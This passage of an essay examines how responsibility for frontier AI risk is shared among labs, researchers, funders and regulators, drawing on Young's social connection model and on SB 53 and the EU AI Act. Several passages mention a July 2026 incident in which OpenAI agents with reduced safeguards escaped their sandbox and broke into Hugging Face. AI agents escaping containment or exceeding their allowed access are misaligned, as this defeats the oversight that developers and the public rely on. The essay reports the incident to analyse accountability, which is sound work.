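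Opinions may have changed a lot since then. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out that the survey predated reasoning models, and it also came two years before the break-in at Hugging Face. Only about 3 percent named existential risk as their greatest worry in 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues acknowledge that people who care about the subject were probably more likely to reply. A survey of researchers can't settle whether they are responsible, but this one suggests that in 2024 many would have recognized a duty if someone had put it to them, at least for systems they thought of as their own.

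### Whether a share in the frontier brings a share of the responsibility

Most respondents also wanted advanced AI models to be open source. That is in some tension with the wish to hold creators responsible, because a creator who has released a model can't take it back.

Konwinski makes a more careful case for openness. He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, and he doesn't want openness at all costs. But he objects that a handful of private companies now decide, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier and which lines of research they may follow. His example is a policy under which Anthropic could silently degrade its AI's responses when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski mainly objected that the company had assumed the decision was its to make.

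He gives two main reasons for letting more people in. The first is that openness produces more innovation, as it did on the internet, whose foundations engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee kept open to everyone. The second is that openness is safer, as in medicine and aviation, which improved when talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He therefore proposes a research commons, in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing power, access to the best models, and public and philanthropic money. He concedes that it would never match the largest labs' budgets, but thinks scarcity might push its members towards ideas the labs overlook.

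Konwinski doesn't discuss who would be responsible for harm. He credits universities with breakthroughs when he complains that they can't access the systems built on those breakthroughs, but that doesn't by itself commit him to accepting blame on their behalf. His case rests mostly on the dangers of concentrated power, and a person can object to a monopoly without being responsible for what the monopolist does.

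Looking forward, though, he and his allies would have to accept some of the responsibility. If the commons trained models near the frontier, its members would control how they built and tested them, would know more than outsiders about the dangers, and could stop. The few-labs view holds OpenAI or Anthropic responsible for the same reasons, which still apply when the money is public. Scientists who only used the commons to study other people's models would take on less responsibility, but they would still have to report what they found. Only those who joined would have these duties, however, and the professor with her scans could stay out.

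### Whether the field is too varied to answer as one

The best objection to holding the whole field responsible is that its researchers do different work. A medical-imaging group and a language-model group may both use neural networks, but they have different data and customers, and their work can cause different harms. Doing machine learning therefore seems too weak a reason to hold the imaging group responsible for a chatbot. Researchers "do not speak with one voice", as the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation put it, and Kou and colleagues themselves warn reformers to allow for the field's diversity.

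One response is that each researcher is responsible for her own work. Dent (2018) argued for this personal obligation in *Ethical Considerations for AI Researchers*. The agencies that deploy a system usually can't assess its data and assumptions, so the burden falls on the people who can. A method that misses only 1 percent of cases may still harm thousands of people, and its maker should think about them. This is sensible advice for someone who builds software to detect tumors. But it concedes the objection, because it makes her responsible for her own software and leaves responsibility for frontier models to those who build them.

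A better reply is that the field is responsible for what its members share. The two groups may submit to the same conferences, review each other's papers and recruit from the same students. Zhong's (2026) position paper *Want Better ML Reviews?* proposes that researchers earn points for good reviewing and redeem them at any of several major conferences, for example for free registration. Such points could work only among people who already belong to one system. Medicine is at least as varied, yet a dermatologist and a heart surgeon both have some responsibility for how their profession trains doctors and handles complaints, even though the dermatologist has no part in the surgeon's mistakes.

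The comparison is too generous to machine learning, which has no licensing board, and it is uncertain whether its conferences could do a similar job. The reply also changes the view it defends. An imaging group that publishes only in medical journals and never reviews for NeurIPS has little influence over the shared standards, and so little responsibility for them. Those who do take part are responsible for the standards themselves: what they reward, what they teach, and which claims they let through. A researcher can have this responsibility even if no lab has ever read her papers, but it does not easily extend to blame for a sandbox that OpenAI failed to seal.

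## The view that everyone is responsible, but unequally

A third view holds that responsibility comes in degrees and kinds, so a few labs and the rest of the field can share it unequally. Suppose a school bus with bad brakes crashes after the driver ignored a warning light, the mechanic skipped an inspection, and the town's voters turned down money for repairs. All of them are partly responsible, but the driver is more responsible than any single voter. The voters may also have a duty to pay for better brakes now, even if nobody would blame them for the crash.

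The philosopher Iris Marion Young developed an influential version of this view in the years before her death in 2006. Her main example was the clothing industry.

### From sweatshops to frontier AI

Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, starts with activists who were asking universities, city governments and shoppers to take responsibility for garment factories on the other side of the world. Most of the workers there were women and girls, some of them 13 or 14 years old. They typically worked 10 to 16 hours a day in peak season, often for much less than the legal minimum wage. Many shoppers found the demand absurd, since the factory owners were the ones mistreating the workers. Yet many people also took it seriously, and Young wanted to explain why.

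Young calls the usual way of assigning responsibility the liability model. Under this model, people are responsible for a harm if their actions caused it and they acted voluntarily, knowing enough about the situation. This works well for a manager who beats his workers, and Young thinks he should be punished, but it works less well for the rest of the supply chain. The retailer J.C. Penney, for example, bought clothes through an American importer, which passed its specifications to an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a contractor, who divided the work among small factories and people sewing at home. Many such factories were close to bankruptcy, and their owners could say that competition left them no money for better wages or ventilation. Nobody could trace a blocked fire exit in one of these factories to a particular customer's purchase.

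Young calls it a structural injustice when many people, pursuing their own aims under accepted rules, together put large groups under threat of domination or deprivation. Under her social connection model, everyone whose actions contribute to such a process shares a responsibility to change it.

Finding one person liable tends to clear the others, but on Young's model a manager's guilt doesn't clear the retailer or the shopper. Liability treats harm as a departure from an acceptable normal state, while Young questions what people regard as normal, such as spending more on advertising than on safe factories. Liability is mainly about past harm, but Young is mainly concerned with changing the process that will otherwise keep causing it. She also thinks nobody can separate out each participant's share of the responsibility or discharge that responsibility alone. A shopper can't change a factory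 by boycotting a brand on her own, so the shopper has to join with others.

The race between frontier labs fits Young's social connection model fairly well. Competition keeps each lab going, and each relies on money, staff and methods from people who are mostly following the ordinary rules of their jobs. The break-in at Hugging Face fits the model badly, because it was a particular event and one company had decided to reduce the safeguards. Someone who accepts Young's view can therefore apply the liability model to the break-in and the social connection model to the race. Young was writing about injustices that people already suffer, while some of the worst dangers of AI have not happened. Applying her model to those dangers goes slightly beyond what she wrote, since the model is mainly about preventing future harm.

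### Four measures and six jobs

Young (2003) raised the objection that this makes "nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything" in her lecture *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*. She replied that people's positions give them different reasons and opportunities to act. A Carnegie Council summary of one of her talks includes her later list of four measures, which she says help people to "reason about where to put one's energies".

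The first measure is power, or how much someone can influence the process. The second is privilege, or how much she gains from the process, which usually also makes a change easier for her to bear. The third is interest, or her stake in changing the process or keeping it as it is. The fourth is collective ability, or how well she can mobilize other people, often through a group she already belongs to.

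Young did not apply these measures to AI. The ratings below are rough judgments about typical cases, and individuals will differ.

| Role | Power | Privilege | Interest in changing course | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive of a frontier lab | Very high; can delay or cancel training | Very high | Mixed; wants to avoid disaster but also to win | High; can negotiate with rivals and governments |
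| Engineer at a frontier lab | Low alone | High, but has a job to lose | Mixed | High; has many colleagues the lab needs |
| University author of a widely used method | Low over the method, higher over public opinion | Moderate; reputation and grants | Much the same as the public's | Moderate; former students and fellow researchers |
| Conference program chair | Moderate; influences what the field rewards | Moderate | Much the same as the public's | High, while in office |
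| Doctoral student in an unrelated area | Very low | Low | Much the same as the public's | Low |
| Chip maker or major funder | High; can attach conditions to chips or money | Very high | Mostly favors more growth | High; deals with several labs or investors |

The chief executive has the heaviest duty. She should delay a training run she thinks is too dangerous, whatever her rivals do, and work for an agreement that would let everyone slow down. If competition stops her from slowing the whole race alone, that is a reason to seek the agreement, which few other people can do.

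The engineer can do little alone, but her position inside the lab matters. Marin, a political theorist, argues that people are responsible for unjust structures as parts of those structures, because their place in them gives them the power to change them. An engineer can refuse to work on a model whose safeguards she thinks are inadequate, and ask her colleagues to do the same. The employees who signed the July statement used a mild form of this power. Bengio's letter urged such people to leave, but Young thinks people may decide how to carry out a shared responsibility, provided they really aim at the result. An engineer could therefore stay and organize. But Risse (2011), in a review of Young's posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice*, points out that others may still criticize her for doing too little, or for doing something that doesn't work. If she stays for five years to change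 the lab from within and nothing changes, it becomes hard to believe she is doing her part.

The university author can't take her method back. Whether or not she is complicit in what labs do with it, she now has a reputation that most researchers lack. If she thinks labs are using the method dangerously, a reporter or a legislator will probably listen to her. Her duty is to speak up, help outside evaluators who need her expertise, and discuss with others in her area what they should publish next.

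A program chair has the more specific duty of using her term to improve what the conference rewards. She might propose that reviewers give more credit to negative results, or ask that papers introducing powerful general methods discuss misuse. She will need other organizers to agree, and the change will matter more if it outlasts her term.

Suppose the doctoral student uses small neural networks to identify birdsong. She may review a few papers and pay for a chatbot, so she has some connection to the frontier but almost no influence over it. Young accepts that nobody can work on every injustice they have a part in, and advises people to concentrate where they can do more. The student could reasonably spend her spare time helping garment workers instead. Her responsibility for frontier AI would then be little more than a citizen's duties, which she also has under the few-labs view.

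The manager of a large pension fund may therefore have a heavier duty than she does, even if he has never read a machine learning paper. The sums involved are large. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, cite an estimate by the news outlet The Information that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. They want investors to ask labs who can stop a dangerous system, publish which labs have answered, and vote accordingly. They also want funds, insurers and cloud providers to provide money, insurance and computing power only to labs that accept outside supervision.

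A chip maker could likewise sell only to labs that accept supervision. If it set this condition for every lab it supplies, none would have to worry that accepting supervision would put it behind the supplier's other customers. But a chip maker profits when labs build faster. Young noticed in other settings that the people with the most power to change a structure often have the greatest interest in preserving it, and she concluded that less powerful people have to put pressure on them. Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and argue that the companies cannot slow down because investors have bet on speed. That now looks too strong, since Anthropic postponed training its next model the month after their paper appeared.

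Companies that use AI also have some responsibility. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, compares them to airlines, which employ their own safety staff even though Boeing or Airbus built the planes. For example, a bank that uses a lab's model to score loan applications chooses which data to enter and whether a person checks the refusals. The essay points out that the EU's AI Act gives such a bank its own duties, including human oversight, monitoring and record-keeping, though these have not yet taken effect. The comparison is less useful for harms that begin inside a lab, like the July break-in.

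### A name for each decision

This view can also narrow the group held responsible. Saying that OpenAI decided to run a test with reduced safeguards doesn't identify who at OpenAI made the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every organization that builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier systems to state publicly who inside it can stop a system, and which person or body answers for letting it run. They want this power to be binding, as in a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station holds the rocket on the ground. Being able to recommend a delay or publish a concern isn't enough.

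They accept an answer only if it identifies a person with the authority to decide, gives the date when the arrangement began, and includes a number that outsiders can check, such as how many decisions changed after someone objected. Someone must also have used the power to stop, or tested it under independent observation. If neither has happened, the organization should admit it.

Each important decision would also have a written record, begun before anyone acted on it. The record would list who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and, later, what happened. The public would see a summary that named the person who decided but not those who objected, so that a junior employee could object without damaging her career. These records would cover earlier choices, including which incidents the company had treated as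 minor, as well as the final release.

This last requirement might have mattered at OpenAI. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a brief by a UN scientific panel, report that the company's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorized traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. If OpenAI had kept such a record, someone would have had to write down in May why the traffic could wait. A colleague could then have challenged that reason, though this might not have prevented the break-in.

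Besides the inside decision-maker, they want an outside supervisor with the power to halt certain actions, and they want labs to publish how long each new system took to build and how long independent experts took to check it. For now, though, they ask labs only to publish their arrangements, which any lab could do without waiting for the others.

Naming people has two risks. If the personal consequences are too severe, managers will choose whatever is easiest to defend. A company could also use the named person as a scapegoat for a failure that many people caused. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge both problems and propose judging whether the person took warnings seriously and decided reasonably on the evidence, rather than judging only the outcome. This would help only if the reviewers are independent of the company. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this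 kind of review, so they have some interest in seeing it adopted.

### Arendt's objection

The political theorist Hannah Arendt distrusted people who confessed to guilt on behalf of a whole group. In the posthumous essay *Collective Responsibility*, Arendt (1987) recalled that Germans had declared after the war that they were all guilty of what the Hitler regime had done to the Jews. She wrote that this sounded noble but mostly helped the people who really were guilty: "Where all are guilty, nobody is." In a 1969 essay, excerpted on the quotation site WIST (2021), she called such confessions "the best possible safeguard against the discovery of culprits".

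Her warning applies to AI. If thousands of researchers respond to an accident at one company by saying that "we" failed, they make it harder to hold that company's executives responsible. A researcher who accepts a share of the blame may feel that she is being humble, but she may also be protecting those executives.

Arendt, however, accepted that people could share responsibility for things they had not done. She thought that guilt was strictly personal and always concerned an act. Young's reply to the objection relies on the same distinction. She wants many people to share the responsibility for changing a structure, but not the guilt of particular wrongdoers. She calls blame "indispensable" to law and morality. On her view, the thugs who beat garment workers and the managers who hired them are guilty. The shopper is not guilty, but she can't say that the factories are none of her business.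 Likewise, an executive who recklessly weakened a safeguard could be guilty of the resulting harm, while a program chair would only have a duty to help prevent more of it.

In principle, this leaves the people who decided as much to blame as before. But Young has some sympathy for factory owners who say that competition forces them to keep wages low, and a lab's chief executive could make a similar excuse about safety. The excuse is weaker for the chief executive, because a company that can arrange hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power has far more choice than a workshop that may close next month.

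In *With Power Comes Responsibility*, McKeown (2024) distinguishes three kinds of structural injustice: those that nobody intends, those that powerful people could reduce but don't, and those that powerful people deliberately maintain. She holds that the people with the most power are the most culpable. The race to build frontier models is probably of the second kind, at least where a lab could accept outside supervision or delay a model and chooses not to. Large groups can also be culpable for their choices. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that Young's model plays down the culpability of American voters for re-electing George W. Bush and so continuing the Iraq war.

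A more serious problem, Barry and Ferracioli argue in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, is that a model concerned mainly with the future seems to excuse people who ignored their responsibility in the past. Suppose a chief executive could have pushed for a joint slowdown in 2026 but did nothing. In 2030 she would have a duty to start pushing, but her four years of inaction would not count against her. She would then have little reason to act in 2026. Barry and Ferracioli also doubt Young's claim that blame tends to make people defensive and so hinders cooperation. They think activists helped mobilize ordinary shoppers by blaming Nike by name.

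The best way to repair Young's model is to blame people who had a responsibility to help change things and could have acted without unreasonable sacrifice, but did nothing, even if they didn't cause the original problem. Barry and Ferracioli say that this would bring the model much closer to liability, and they are right, but the change still seems worth making. The blame would still be unequal. A chief executive who never sought an agreement would deserve a lot of it, an engineer who kept quiet about a danger would deserve less, and the student working on birdsong would deserve almost none.

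## How many organizations build frontier models, and whom the rules name

Dividing responsibility by role only works if people can tell a frontier lab from any other developer. The number of frontier labs ranges from two under a strict definition to more than twenty under a loose one. The usual guess of perhaps a dozen is reasonable under a fairly generous definition.

### Counting the developers

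The loosest count includes every organization that produced a notable model. The full version of Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists 102 such models for 2025. Companies alone produced 93 of them, or 91.2 percent, and universities alone produced two. An earlier release of the chapter listed 95 models, 87 of them from companies alone. Both sets of figures come from Epoch AI's database, which grew between the February 12 and April 22 snapshots. The additions raised the count for the United States from 50 to 59, for China from 30 to 35, and for South Korea from five to eight.

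Companies' share of over 90 percent does not show how many companies there are. Stanford HAI's chart lists 20 organizations, led by OpenAI with 20 models, Google with 14, Alibaba with 11 and Anthropic with seven. The list is incomplete, since LG AI Research, the only South Korean organization on it, made only four of the country's eight models. It also includes at least one organization that is not a frontier lab, the University of Illinois, which made three notable models, as many as Nvidia.

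A stricter count includes only developers whose best model comes close to the strongest one. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Through May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had the highest score, 159. Google, Anthropic and Meta were within five points. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, was just under eight points behind, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Alibaba and Z.ai, also Chinese, trailed by nine points, and xAI and DeepSeek by 12 or 13. These scores are uncertain by several points, and the ranges for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 (148 to 159) and GPT-5.5 Pro (156 to 167) overlap.

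Later in the year, the very top narrowed to two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. On September 16, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162.

Lawmakers often count by training compute instead. This is hard because most leading developers keep the number secret. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, GPT-5 6.6 × 10²⁵, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 3.3 × 10²⁵ and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max 1.5 × 10²⁵. It labels all of these except the Claude figure "speculative". Its estimates for recent models from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴. Google's Gemini models have no estimate, although Google almost certainly trains above 10²⁵.

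| Measure | Cut-off | Organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Notable models in 2025 | At least one | More than 20 |
| Notable models in 2025 | At least three | At least 14 |
| ECI, to May 2026 | Within 5 points of the leader | At least 4 |
| ECI, to May 2026 | Within 8 points | At least 5 |
| ECI, to May 2026 | Within 13 points | At least 9 |
| ECI, September 2026 | Top three models | 2 |
| Estimated training compute | Above 10²⁶ FLOP | At least 1 |
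| Estimated training compute | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | At least 4 |
| Estimated training compute | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | At least 7 |

The compute rows are the least reliable. When a developer doesn't disclose a model's compute, Epoch AI estimates it from the developer's hardware or from the number of operations that the model's design and data would require. Stanford HAI explains that if neither method is possible, Epoch AI may infer compute from benchmark performance. A compute count that includes such estimates is partly a measure of capability, so its agreement with the capability count is weak evidence that either is right.

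Capability is the most useful measure for assigning responsibility, because what a model can do determines most of the harm it might cause. Eight points on the ECI correspond to about four months of progress, so 13 points correspond to roughly half a year. "Perhaps a dozen" therefore fairly describes the number of developers within about six months of the lead: the nine in the table, Amazon since it released its Ergo model in December, and perhaps one or two more. The number is three or four if only the leaders are to be held responsible.

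### How far behind the followers are

The choice of cut-off matters more because the leaders aren't years ahead. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. For each major open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Ergo was 175.

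The lag grows every day until the next release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the closed frontier when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind by December 3, when it was still the best open-weight model in the world. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was then 177 days behind. By this measure, the strongest Chinese open-weight developer is about three months ahead of the strongest American one and about three months behind the closed frontier.

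Other measures give longer lags. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model in October, scored as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models* found that open models trailed by four to six months on nine benchmarks with public questions and by eight to ten months on eight with private questions. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. If so, the longer lag is more accurate.

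All these figures compare models that the public can use. Raschka warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so an outsider three months behind the best public model may be considerably further behind the best private one. Unreleased models can also do harm, as the July break-in showed. It involved a model that OpenAI had not yet deployed.

The gap in points also changes from month to month. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in September 2026. By early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The two gaps may not be strictly comparable because the index sometimes changes its tests. But closed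 labs had released stronger models in between, and Mozilla had already observed that the gap resets with every release cycle.

Mozilla also estimated the lag from the length of tasks that models can complete, using data from the evaluation group METR. Open models were about 4.4 months behind. Since the task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, the leading closed models could handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. The task length for open models doubled faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year, but two fitted lines are weak evidence for that forecast.

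### How fast the price of catching up falls

A follower usually needs much less compute than the developer that got there first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, estimated how fast the compute needed falls in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For a fixed level of capability, such as a score of 30 on Artificial Analysis' index, the paper finds the first model to reach that level and each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before it. It then fits a line through those models, and the slope gives the yearly fall in compute.

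For models from 2023 to 2025, the median fall across the levels was 16-fold a year. An average weighted toward the levels with better data was about 60-fold. Earlier research found a fall of only about threefold a year, but it covered pretraining alone, from 2012 to 2023.

The difference greatly affects who can match a leading lab's results. Suppose a lab reaches some capability with 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed falls threefold in a year, reaching the same capability would then take about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which still excludes nearly everyone. A 16-fold fall would bring it to about 6 × 10²⁴, roughly what Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, and a 60-fold fall to less than 2 × 10²⁴.

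An early objection to the estimate was that inefficient models inflate it. If a company wastes compute on the first model to reach some level, the next company to reach it will seem to have improved efficiency more than it did. Critics singled out Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. Removing both lowers the weighted average from about 57 to 44 and doesn't change the median, so those two can't account for most of the result.

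The general worry is still sound, and Grok 4 illustrates it. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 with an ECI score of 147. Less than seven months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with, by Epoch AI's estimates, about an eighty-sixth of the compute. But GPT-5 had scored 150 a month after Grok 4, with less than a seventh of Grok 4's compute. AI methods did not become seven times more efficient in a month, so Grok 4 used far more compute than it needed to reach 147.

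The estimated yearly fall also depends heavily on the level chosen, and was about twofold at one level and nearly 30,000-fold at another. MIRI forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to 200-fold, which includes the older estimate of threefold. The safest conclusion is that catching up gets cheaper quickly, probably by more than threefold a year.

Leading labs make it cheaper for others to catch up. Other developers can train small models on the outputs of larger ones, and it helps them to know that a capability is possible before they pay to develop it. A lab that is first to reach a dangerous capability should expect others to have it within a year or so, even if it never publishes its methods.

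### A wider group later

No one has control over a particular model until they can build it, so followers aren't yet responsible for it, even if they keep getting closer. When a drug's patent expires, twenty factories may start making it. Each has to test its own pills, but none is answerable for what the original company sold ten years earlier. Similarly, Moonshot became responsible for a model at the level of Claude Fable 5.1 when it trained one. It didn't share responsibility for Anthropic's model in September just because it was going to catch up in November.

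Moonshot's arrival does not relieve Anthropic of any responsibility either. The first lab to reach a capability decides when the world has to start dealing with it and how much warning others get. The warning may matter more than the timing if software companies need those months to fix flaws in their products.

When more developers catch up quickly, the group building frontier models grows, but it still doesn't include the whole field of machine learning. The professor who writes tumor software does not become a frontier developer just because someone in Beijing has trained a language model cheaply. She would join the group only if training became cheap enough for her department to do it and she took part.

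How wide the group eventually becomes depends on what people are trying to do with AI. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a rich developer, which keeps spending more on training, with a poorer one, which spends the same amount every year. Both benefit from better chips and methods. If both start with effective compute C₀, the rich developer has bᵗC₀ after t years and the poorer one has aᵗC₀, where b is greater than a and a is greater than 1. The gap in performance is then

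P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀)

where P is the measure of performance. If P has a maximum, as an exam has a top mark of 100 percent, both developers get closer and closer to the same limit and the gap shrinks towards zero. If P is the logarithm of compute, the gap is t(log b − log a), which grows forever.

If the rich developer's effective compute grows tenfold a year and the poorer one's fourfold, then after five years the first has 100,000 times what it started with and the second about 1,000 times. An exam that both developers' models can now pass would not show the difference. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks her coding agent's work every few hours and only wants it to be correct. Correctness has a limit of 100 percent, so a cheap model will eventually serve her as well as an expensive one. The other wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible,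 so she will always benefit from the bigger model.

The same distinction applies to harm. If a model needs only a fixed level of capability to help someone make a particular weapon, every follower will eventually reach that level, and governments will have to deal with many developers. If the danger comes from being better than everyone else's defenses, a few rich companies will remain the main concern. Fogelson and colleagues expect both kinds of danger. Their argument is about the long run and doesn't include an estimate of how soon the gap will close, but it is a reason for governments to prepare rules for dozens of developers while there are still about twelve.

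### Whom the rules name

Governments have had to draw lines before anyone agreed on a count. California, the European Union and the White House each drew theirs differently.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

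Every frontier developer has to publish basic information about a new frontier model when releasing it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The revenue test exempts a small company from these additional requirements, even if it pays for an enormous training run.

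SB 53 gives an ordinary researcher no duties. A university group that trains a model with 10²² operations uses one ten-thousandth of the law's threshold. The law does protect employees of frontier developers who work on critical safety risks and report a serious danger. This division is sensible because such an employee may know about a problem she has no power to fix.

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold ten times lower, presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties began to apply in August 2025. A provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than expected for that amount of computation. The Commission can also designate a model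 below the threshold as a systemic risk, for instance because it has a great many users.

Article 2 of the Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A doctoral student can therefore invent a training method, test it and publish a paper without becoming a provider under the Act. If her university publicly releases a general-purpose model, it may have to adopt a copyright policy and provide a summary of the training data, but the heavier duties would apply only to a model with systemic risk.

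It is unclear whether the exemption for testing before release still applies once models have escaped their sandbox, as they did in the July break-in. SB 53 suits this sort of case better because it addresses internal use.

The White House named companies instead of setting a threshold. Under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. They are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Academic researchers are involved only if one of the companies hires them as auditors.

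Nobody can dispute who is on a list of names, but such a list is easy to get wrong. The six companies on this one include Nvidia, though it is best known for selling chips to the others. The list omits Amazon, even though it made the best American open-weight model, and all Chinese developers. A company that reaches the frontier next spring will not be on the list unless somebody adds it.

All three sets of rules put the main duties on developers and leave the rest of the field almost entirely alone. The professor's tumor software may come under the EU's separate rules for high-risk systems if she sells it to hospitals, but those rules concern her own product. The focus on developers gives some support to the few-labs view, but less than it appears to, because lawmakers also have practical reasons to regulate a dozen companies instead of 100,000 people. They could exempt most researchers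 for those reasons and still think that researchers share some responsibility.

### Models that fall below the line

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the Californian threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he also thinks outsiders have generally overestimated the company's training compute. If he is right, a law that uses this threshold may miss many frontier models.

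Anthropic's and California's counts cover the same main stages of training, so the difference between them does not come from one count leaving out the stages after pretraining, which would make its total smaller. SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays a clarification by McCandlish that Anthropic's figure also includes the training after pretraining.

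The EU's Act and SB 53 may still differ in how they treat synthetic data, meaning training data that another model generates. Under the recitals of the EU's Act, the total includes the compute used to produce such data. SB 53 doesn't mention it. A company could use a lot of compute to train a large model, have it generate training data for a smaller one, and then count only the smaller model's own training compute under California's law. Nothing in McCandlish's statement suggests that Anthropic relies on this, but a regulator would want to know whether it does.

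Although most of Anthropic's models are below the threshold, a single model above it would be enough to make the company a frontier developer under SB 53. A commenter on backslashN's post argues that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and guesses 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5. This is an outsider's guess, and the announcement made him revise his estimate for a different Claude model. If it is right, Fable 5 alone makes Anthropic a frontier developer. Anthropic also easily passes the revenue test.

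However, California's law doesn't cover every model a frontier developer makes. The duties to publish information before a release and to report incidents apply to frontier models. A company could count as a frontier developer because of one giant model while its customers mostly use smaller ones, about which the state would require much less information.

McCandlish said that relying on the compute threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. He also said that Anthropic cannot know other developers' training data, so it is unclear how he could be sure about OpenAI's models. A lower threshold might not have brought the incident under regulation either, because most of the incidents SB 53 requires developers to report involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the break-in apparently caused none of these.

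Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most companies, because he believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors and so has more models between the two thresholds. If he is right, that would weaken the natural suspicion that a large company wants more rules for its smaller rivals. His claim about efficiency is plausible, but it is also a flattering one for a company to make about itself.

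The lower threshold would still miss some followers. By Epoch AI's estimate, Kimi K2.5 used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over half of the new threshold, and it scored higher than Grok 4. A regulator could keep lowering the threshold to include such models, but each reduction would also cover more developers who are nowhere near the frontier.

The announcement also worries people who want an international agreement to slow AI down. Many proposed agreements rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. backslashN discusses one called Plan A, under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances, on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to use them. If a frontier model needs less compute than expected, a smaller, unmonitored cluster might be enough. The commenter replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need, which he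 thinks could still be 10²⁶ or more.

Regulators could measure something other than compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures, but pointed out that pretraining loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could have very different capabilities. McCandlish wants rules to be based on a model's capabilities and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run.

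Spending might be a simpler way to identify the companies. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. However efficient its models are, a company spending at that rate could not be mistaken for a university department. But a spending threshold would miss a company that followed the leaders on a much smaller budget. It would also catch a big cloud provider that trains no models of its own, unless the rule also depended on what the money was for.

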